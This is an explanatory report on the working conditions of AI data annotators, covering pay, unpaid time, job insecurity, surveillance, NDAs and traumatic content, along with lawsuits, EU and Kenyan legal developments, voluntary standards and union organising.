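For their report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week, which would come to $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid.

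| Employment status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and respondents read in its introduction that one aim was to support worker organisations. The figure for contractors, who have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay in the US, comes from only 21 people. The percentages therefore describe the people who answered rather than all US annotators.

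Pay is far lower in East Africa. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers, interviewed 32 current and recent workers at Sama's offices in Kenya and Uganda. Sama's lowest salary in Kenya rose in August 2025 to 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month, or about $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week. Fairwork confirmed that Sama paid on time and above the legal minimum wage.

Older contracts show a similar range. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions by Using the European General Data Protection Regulation* (2026), Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues helped five workers in Kenya and Nigeria demand their employment records from Sama and Teleperformance, another outsourcing firm. European law entitles people to the personal data a company holds about them, and it can cover workers in Africa if the company sends their data through Europe. Four of the five received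 a contract or appointment letter. Monthly pay ranged from 30,000 to 60,000 shillings including allowances, or about $230 to $460 at Fairwork's exchange rate. The workers mostly moderated social media rather than labelling data for language models, and Tighanimine and colleagues do not present them as a representative sample.

Advertised rates for experts are much higher. Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers for a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a copywriting post that promised at least $45 an hour. Longreads quotes a passage in which Dzieza mentions a playwright who made $10,000 a month. But workers can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours of work they will get.

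Mercor's own totals suggest many contractors get few hours. In May 2026, its weekly payments averaged roughly $470 per active contractor. Someone paid $45 an hour would earn that in about ten and a half hours. Over a year, $470 a week comes to about $24,000, close to the figure for the US data workers in the union's survey. The average includes general annotators, people in poorer countries and professionals who only want a few hours, so it doesn't show what a full-time expert could earn.

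### From the advertised rate to the effective rate

Unpaid time lowers the amount that annotators earn for each hour they give to the job:

effective rate = advertised rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

The table applies this to two invented annotators over four weeks. Both take unpaid tests, wait for tasks to appear and lose some pay when a reviewer rejects their work or they exceed a task's time limit.

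| | General annotator | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised rate | $15 | $50 |
| Paid hours | 100 | 40 |
| Unpaid tests and training | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Unpaid waiting | 16 hours | 10 hours |
| Rejected or late work | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Total earned | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| Effective rate | $12.00 | $33.33 |

The general annotator loses a fifth of the advertised rate and the expert loses a third. The expert loses more because tests and waiting take up a larger share of a short project. At $12 an hour, the general annotator would earn less than Missouri's 2025 minimum wage of $13.75.

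The hours in this example are invented, but annotators report each kind of loss. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 53% of respondents said they received no pay for qualification tests, and 26% said they received none for training. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Twenty-two respondents had worked out their effective rate, and about 16 of them thought it had at some point fallen below the minimum wage.

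Outsource Accelerator reports that an earlier, broader Fairwork survey covered 752 workers in 94 countries who used 15 online platforms, including Scale AI's. They earned an average of $2.15 an hour and spent an average of 26.8% of their time on unpaid activities, such as looking for tasks. With that share of time unpaid, an advertised rate of $15 an hour would come to about $11 for each hour worked.

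Rejected work can cost workers more than the example assumes. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a client can refuse to pay for finished tasks, and Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a client that rejected workers' tasks in bulk.

Salaried staff can also work unpaid hours. Sama's workers told Fairwork that compulsory meetings, corrections to earlier tasks and wellness sessions could go unpaid. After Fairwork raised this, Sama changed its overtime policy to count these activities as work.

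Experts sometimes hide some of the time they work. A television producer told Dzieza that he switched off Mercor's time-tracking software while reading instructions, because he feared losing the project if he went over the target time. Mercor's records would then understate how long the work took, which could make the target look reasonable.

### Security of work

Sama employs its annotators on fixed-term contracts and, as of October 2025, offered no permanent ones, even to people with several years' service. Between contracts, workers may be "benched", meaning they wait without pay for a possible renewal. Sama now matches contract lengths to projects, which Fairwork counts as an improvement, but Fairwork still lowered Sama's overall score from 5 out of 10 in 2023 to 3 in 2025. Stricter scoring may explain part of the fall, since Fairwork gave credit for promises in 2023, but in 2025 only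 for changes it could confirm. Sama also refused to let Fairwork enter its offices or run a company-wide survey.

Some of the contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained were short. One Teleperformance worker had a three-month contract. Sama renewed another worker's contract twice for a year, then for a week, and then for three months. Many data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have no written terms at all, according to *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ.

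General annotators in the United States also have insecure jobs. The median respondent to the union's survey had been with their employer for one year. About 31% had been suspended, usually without pay, and automated systems can trigger a suspension. One Outlier worker was locked out for three months before a manager intervened.

In September 2025, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their employment. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, instead holds the clients responsible for the terms, as the title of its *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) indicates. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* cites SOMO's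 finding that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. This figure does not show how many annotators work under any particular term.

Experts are paid more than other annotators but are no more assured of future work. One writer Dzieza interviewed joined a well-paid Mercor project that stopped two days later. Another of her projects paid $8 an hour less for harder tasks. She applied for dozens of jobs and got three.

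When Mercor replaced its Meta project Musen with Nova, it cut pay by 24%, to $16 an hour, for work that Futurism describes as extremely similar. Someone working 20 hours a week would earn $100 less a week. The new rate was below California's minimum wage. According to Dzieza, a supervisor said Mercor would not recruit in states with a minimum wage above $16, but would let people there who were already on the project continue.

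Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that projects can pause or end at any time because clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The explanation fits how developers buy data, which is to order a batch, train a model on it and then decide whether they need more. But a vendor could pay a retainer during pauses or give notice before it cuts rates, so uncertain demand doesn't by itself determine how much of the risk annotators bear.

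### Surveillance

In 2023, Sama stopped using software that monitored workers' screens. In 2025, workers told Fairwork they were still closely supervised, with strict targets and control over toilet visits. Sama says its new system bases daily targets on a team's average performance so that the targets fit within normal hours. But if the whole team already rushes or works unpaid overtime, the average will include that extra effort.

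Many US raters work from home, and 69% of the survey's respondents had to meet estimated times for tasks. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, so many could not tell how close they were to losing work.

Mercor can monitor its experts at least as closely as an outsourcing office monitors its workers. Its tracking software, Insightful, records activity on contractors' own computers. According to Dzieza, it prompts people who stop typing for a few minutes to say whether they are working, and time it classifies as unproductive can be deducted from their pay. This method is poorly suited to work that requires thought, since a lawyer may stop typing to work through a difficult clause.

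Vendors say they need tracking software to measure hours accurately and catch people who use chatbots. The earlier studies of crowd workers showed that chatbot use is a real problem, but the software can't detect a second device, and workers can turn it off.

### Secrecy

Both groups sign non-disclosure agreements. The two Sama agreements that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained cover information about employees and the company's operations as well as business secrets. They last for five years after the job ends and allow Sama to seek a court order against a worker who breaks them. A worker could reasonably fear that they forbid discussion of hours or targets.

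Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* reports that researchers approached 110 data workers in Kenya and 68 refused to talk. Organisers blamed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Some workers may have refused for other reasons, but every study that relies on interviews is limited because it leaves out workers who are afraid to speak.

Secrecy also keeps some annotators from knowing what their work is for. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* describes an investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped a secret US military unit through the data platform Appen.

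The main drawback for experts may be the harm to their careers. Mercor contractors can't describe a project in any detail, so a year of writing legal rubrics adds little to a CV. Data vendors benefit, because annotators who can't prove what they have done will find it harder to ask another vendor for higher pay.

### Exposure to disturbing material

Some general annotators spend whole shifts on violent or sexual material. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, a 404 Media report from Nairobi, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who labelled pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day. He then worked a second job, playing an AI companion in sexual conversations. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Koebler writes that other labellers had similar symptoms, without giving figures for how common they are, and that many earn only a few dollars a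 day. Asia now helps to lead the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better conditions.

A former moderator in Ghana said he had read up to 700 violent or sexually explicit texts a day, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*. Reading 700 in an eight-hour shift would mean one every 41 seconds.

Workers may not know what they are agreeing to. One document in the Sama files described the job as helping a community and resolving enquiries. It mentioned reports of abusive content, but not the kind of material involved or the risk of psychological harm. Sama left content moderation in March 2023, and its illness policy now covers mental health conditions caused by work.

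In the US survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. A Telus rater who had watched videos of people dying feared that opting out would leave them with no tasks. Of the survey respondents, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. Where support exists, confidentiality rules can discourage workers from using it. A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* (2025) had nightmares but feared that describing the content in therapy would break a non-disclosure agreement.

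Experts also handle such material, often in red-teaming, where annotators try to make a model misbehave. *I Work in Hollywood. Everyone Who Used to Make TV Is Now Secretly Training AI*, by a television writer, describes generating scenes of sex and decapitation and getting models to give bomb-making instructions. A writer who moves between projects may see such material only occasionally, while a moderator may see it every day. These accounts don't show whether experts suffer less harm. They also don't show how much of the illness the work caused, because none of them compares annotators with similar people in other jobs, though the link is plausible for people who view such material all day.

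### Why people take the work and stay

Many US respondents wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved. They valued working from home and choosing their hours, particularly if they were ill, disabled or caring for children. About a third reported a disability. One rater moved to online work after catching Covid three times in a campus job.

Expert work attracts people in very different positions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees earning extra money in the evenings and new graduates who can't find a job. A paused project is an inconvenience for someone with a salary but may leave a laid-off copywriter unable to pay rent. In the US survey, which mostly covered general annotators, 45% of respondents had no other job.

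Flexibility is also less valuable when tasks are scarce. Dzieza's interviewees dropped family meals and worked late at night because a batch of tasks could disappear within minutes of its release. They could decline any task, but they couldn't choose when there was enough work to earn a living.

### Local wages or the client's revenue

OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a price of $12.50 an hour, while the Kenyan annotators took home between $1.32 and $2, according to a 2023 TIME investigation. Sama said they could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered offices, team leaders and quality checks. Annotators therefore took home 11% to 16% of the contract price on TIME's figures, or 12% to 30% on Sama's.

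Mercor pays its contractors about two thirds of what its customers pay, but the contractors cover their own workspace, taxes and health insurance out of that share. Sama provides offices and gives private health insurance to staff on fixed-term contracts, so comparing only the share each company pays its workers makes Mercor look more generous than it is.

Outsourcing firms usually prefer to compare pay with local wages, but a wage can be normal for a country and still be too low to support a family. Sama meets the legal minimum, and an annotator may reasonably prefer its salary to the alternatives. Kenya's government promotes outsourcing as a source of jobs for young people. Sama says it bases its pay on the Anker method, a standard way to estimate a living wage. Fairwork found that Sama's version left dependants out of food costs, so its lowest salaries remained below independent estimates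 of a living wage. Workers in both countries described living "hand to mouth", and some relied on loans.

The union's report contrasts annotators' wages with the profits of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Those profits also come from advertising, software and cloud services, so they show that clients could afford to pay more but not how much the annotation is worth to them. The gap between a client's price and an annotator's pay is more informative, because both are for the same hour of work. Vendors rarely publish this gap, and the report recommends telling annotators what it is.

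### Do poor conditions produce poor labels?

Annotators often argue that their working conditions also damage the data. The argument is most convincing for time limits. A Telus rater said the system paid only for the estimated time, even when a task took longer. At $15 an hour, a task estimated at five minutes pays $1.25. Someone who spends ten minutes checking it properly earns $7.50 an hour, so careful work lowers a rater's hourly pay.

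More than half of the survey's respondents whose tasks had estimated times thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Over 60% sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. This may protect quality if the task goes to someone with more time or knowledge, but the annotator loses paid work.

Time pressure can also lead annotators to use the kind of AI output they are supposed to improve on. A GlobalLogic rater said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on research. If Gemini's answer is wrong, a rater who relies on it may approve the same mistake in the model being tested.

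Dzieza reports a similar case among experts. A retail specialist had to write tasks that a model would fail, and her target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software and asked chatbots to help her write the tasks. Her account directly links the tighter limit to breaking the vendor's rules, but it covers one person and doesn't show whether her tasks became worse.

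Poor training and instructions may matter as much to the quality of the work as time. In the survey, 46% of respondents said that, several times a week or more, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. One fact-checker guessed that bad instructions caused three quarters of unusable work. Google's raters could skip answers outside their expertise until late 2024, when Google began telling them to judge the parts they understood. If these accounts are right, raising pay without improving the instructions would leave many errors in place.

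The evidence on pay itself is weaker. In a 2009 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led people to complete more tasks but not to do them more accurately. The tasks were simple, such as putting images in order. The result may not apply to a doctor deciding whether to spend another hour on a rubric, and higher pay could also attract or keep better doctors.

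Turnover probably harms quality when guidelines are long and experience helps. One GlobalLogic rater had become good at judging a model's accuracy and tone before managers moved her to unrelated tasks. But long service could also spread a mistake among raters, and there are no figures linking these workers' time in the job to their accuracy.

None of the surveys or investigations described here measured label accuracy. OpenAI and Nvidia published agreement rates, but neither company compared annotators on different pay or time limits. A vendor could test whether these conditions affect the quality of the work by randomly assigning annotators to different pay rates, time limits or contract lengths and comparing their results on the hidden test tasks that vendors already use. For open-ended expert work, a second expert would have to judge quality without knowing how much the first was paid.

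## Legal claims, company standards and worker organising

Annotators who work unpaid hours can usually claim minimum-wage or overtime pay only if the law treats them as employees. Clarkson Law Firm explains that employees in California also have rights to rest breaks and repayment of work expenses. Outlier and Mercor treat their annotators as contractors, and some annotators have argued in court that vendors like these are their employers. Outsourcing firms such as Sama employ their annotators, so the dispute there is whether the client is also responsible for them.

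### California's ABC test

California law presumes that a worker is an employee. A company that wants to treat someone as a contractor must prove all three parts of the ABC test, as King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* sets out:

- **A.** The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B.** The work falls outside the company's usual business.
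- **C.** The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind as the work.

Suppose a vendor in San Francisco hires a retired chemistry teacher as a contractor to grade a model's answers. She chooses her hours and can decline any task. The vendor sets her pay, writes the grading guidelines, limits each task to 20 minutes and takes screenshots while she works.

Part A is arguable, because her choice of hours suggests independence while the time limits and screenshots suggest control. Part B is harder for the vendor to meet, because it sells graded data and hired her to grade data. It could reply that it only runs a marketplace connecting experts with developers, but this is less convincing if it checks her work and sells the finished dataset itself. The vendor would fail part C unless she already did similar work for clients of her own, and failing any one part makes her an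 employee.

Some experts may fall outside the test. California, for example, exempts certain freelance writers, editors and translators who can negotiate their rates and meet other conditions. For these workers, courts use an older test that weighs many factors, chiefly the company's control over the work. A vendor that offers everyone the same fixed rate would struggle to rely on this exemption.

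Employee status would not guarantee steady work. Most American employers can dismiss staff at short notice, so a vendor could still end a project as abruptly as Mercor ended Musen.

### The suits against Scale AI and Surge AI

Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. His complaint alleged that Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour but used an algorithm to reduce or refuse payment when work ran past a time limit (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025). If half the time on a task went unpaid, a $30 hourly rate would fall to $15, which was below California's minimum wage. An employee could claim the difference, but a contractor could not.

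McKinney also alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed after mediation to pay $12.5 million, and the court gave the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked for Scale as contributors while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, including those who worked through the staffing firm HireArt.

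King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, argues that the payment reflects how hard it would be for Scale to pass parts A and B. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial. Scale denied liability, and a settlement sets no precedent that annotators elsewhere can use.

Clarkson, which brought McKinney's case, filed a similar one against Surge AI in May 2025. The central allegation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025), is that Surge deliberately misclassified its annotators and gained a "major windfall in labor costs". The suit names Meta and OpenAI among the clients whose projects the annotators worked on. It is a proposed class action, so a court must agree before one worker can sue on behalf of the others.

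Arbitration clauses can prevent such cases from reaching a public ruling. They send disputes to a private decision-maker and often require each worker to bring a separate claim, which is rarely worthwhile for a few hundred dollars. In June 2026, a start-up that supplies workers to train models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked a Texas federal judge to send a misclassification suit to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

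Public authorities can sue or investigate without these restrictions, but the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale in May 2025, on the same day that another former worker sued the company, according to Gazetteer SF. In a case outside AI, the city of San Francisco got a gig staffing company to pay a penalty and reclassify all its California workers as employees, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*.

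### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in October 2024. Like the ABC test, it presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, but only after the worker shows facts that indicate control and direction. Each country decides what counts as control and direction under its own law and practice, taking the EU court's decisions into account, so the same annotator could be an employee in one country and a contractor in another.

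The directive also limits management by software, and most of these rules protect genuine contractors too. A platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. It may not collect workers' data while they are neither working nor offering to work, or use their data to infer their emotional state. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of such decisions, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks.

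The directive applies to platform work performed in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere and has no European office. It covers online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It would therefore cover someone in Vienna who grades answers for a company in San Francisco, provided that the company organises paid work at a client's request and uses automated monitoring or decision-making. It would not cover an annotator in Nairobi, even one working for a European client.

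EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but annotators there would have to wait for the national law, because a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. For contracts that began before the deadline and continue after it, the presumption applies only from that date, so it gives annotators no new claim to earlier unpaid hours.

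### Kenyan cases on the client's responsibility

Content moderators in Kenya have asked the courts to hold Meta responsible for workers employed by its contractors. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued both companies in 2022, alleging exploitation and retaliation for trying to form a union. A larger group sued in 2023 after Sama stopped moderating for Meta and dismissed them. They alleged that Majorel, which took over the work, had refused to hire former Sama workers.

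Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases because it had no presence in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The employment court ruled that it could hear both. In an interim ruling in June 2023, a judge also treated Meta as the moderators' main employer, since it supplied the work and the digital workplace and set the standards. The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's challenges in September 2024, which allowed the cases to proceed towards trial.

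The appeal ruling allowed Meta to face trial but did not decide whether it owed anyone compensation. The reasoning of the 2023 ruling could still matter for annotators, because an AI developer also supplies the tasks, often specifies the guidelines and may provide the software. A developer that receives only a finished dataset would be in a stronger legal position than one whose own system the annotators log into. A Kenyan bill introduced in 2024 would have made outsourcing firms, rather than their clients, answerable for employment claims.

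### The Mercor breach

Data-protection claims do not depend on employment status, so contractors can bring them too. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that companies use to connect their software to language models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed the attack had affected it. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, puts the reported theft at several terabytes.

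The first contractors sued on 1 April, according to HR Dive. Three weeks later, *USA*, an extract from a Wall Street Journal article (Bindley, 2026), reported at least seven proposed class actions. The data that allegedly leaked included recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor had collected much of this through its AI interviews and tracking software, so the breach made its screening and surveillance a security risk for the people it monitored.

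Some plaintiffs also allege that, before the breach, Mercor shared the results of monitoring their computers with clients and used their recorded interviews to train AI models. One suit claims that Mercor broke federal rules by sharing background checks with partners. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" and would present the facts in court.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attack may also have exposed developers' training methods, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Meta paused its work with Mercor, so some of the people whose data leaked may have lost income as well.

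### noyb's complaints about Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Each complaint concerns one freelance worker on Outlier. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers.

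Two of the five GDPR complaints against Scale AI went to Austria's regulator, and one each went to the regulators of France, Italy and the Netherlands. A company with a main office in the EU normally deals with a single lead regulator, but Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale has no such office. The regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same practices.

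The complaints allege three kinds of breach:

- **Tracking.** Outlier's website allegedly sent data about workers to outside companies, including TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint describes a tool that logged cursor movements and typing.
- **Face scans.** Workers allegedly had to verify their identity repeatedly through a company called Persona.
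- **Unanswered requests.** Scale allegedly ignored workers who asked for copies of their data. The Sama and Teleperformance workers in Kenya and Nigeria used the same right to obtain their contracts.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It said it checks identity and monitors work to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately, among other reasons. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, points out that Outlier's privacy policy also describes sharing personal information with advertising and social-media networks for marketing. Scale's reasons are stronger for identity checks than for sharing data with social networks.

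The consent argument is also difficult, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and people who need the income may feel unable to refuse. Scale also has a screen-recording tool, separate from the website trackers, for which its August 2026 notice cites "legitimate interests" rather than consent. This legal ground requires a company to weigh its needs against workers' rights. The tool captures the screen about once a minute, and the images may include private messages or other tabs. Workers can refuse, but then cannot do paid work on projects that require it.

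Under the same notice, automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. If no person decides on the suspension, this would conflict with the Platform Work Directive once a country has adopted it. The face scans may be easier to defend, since the directive prohibits searching a database to identify someone but does not prohibit checking a selfie against that person's own identity document.

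The regulators had made no findings by early November. They can order a company to change its practices or fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Four percent of Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million is about $35 million.

### Voluntary standards

Some companies have promised annotators more than the law requires. In 2022, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, published guidelines for buying data work. Anthropic includes a short statement on crowd workers in its system cards. The table compares both with Fairwork's scores.

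| Standard | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI's guidelines | Pay above the local living wage, a pilot before each project, suitable workers, tested instructions and a way for workers to raise problems | The companies themselves |
| Anthropic's system cards | Platforms that share its belief in fair pay, commit to safe working practices everywhere and follow its wellness standards | Anthropic, through its contracts with platforms |
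| Fairwork's scores | Fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation | Fairwork's researchers, using interviews and company documents |

The Partnership on AI's guidelines are the most practical for a developer because they address causes of both poor pay and poor data. For instance, a pilot can show that a task's time limit is too short. But the organisation does not certify companies that use the guidelines, so a developer can endorse them without proving that any worker received a living wage.

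Anthropic could enforce its standards by refusing to renew a contract, so it has more influence over a platform than an outside group does. But its cards don't include an hourly minimum or any inspection results, so readers can't tell whether a platform has ever failed to meet the standards. Fairwork publishes its findings, including unfavourable ones, but it can't force companies to give it access. Sama, for example, kept the researchers out of its offices.

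### Organising by annotators

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok or ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Its founders included workers from different outsourcing firms, which matters because clients can move their contracts between firms. In April 2025, moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance to press technology companies for common standards across their suppliers.

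The Data Labelers Association, also in Kenya, focuses on people who label data, many of whom work through online platforms. It campaigns for written contracts, fair pay and mental health support. It has drawn public attention to conditions that non-disclosure agreements usually hide, but platform workers have little power to make a vendor negotiate. In March 2024, Scale closed its Remotasks platform to workers in Kenya and several other countries at short notice.

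American raters have won at least one pay rise. After a campaign with the Alphabet workers' union, people who rated Google's search results and adverts for the data company Appen began earning $14 to $14.50 an hour in January 2023, up from as little as $10. For someone working 29 hours a week, an extra $4 an hour adds up to about $6,000 a year. Those raters were Appen employees, but independent contractors have less protection. Federal law does not give them the right to unionise, and antitrust law may treat an agreement among them on minimum rates as price-fixing.

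Organisers also have trouble finding other annotators, who often work alone at home on projects with code names. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, and bars platforms from monitoring it.
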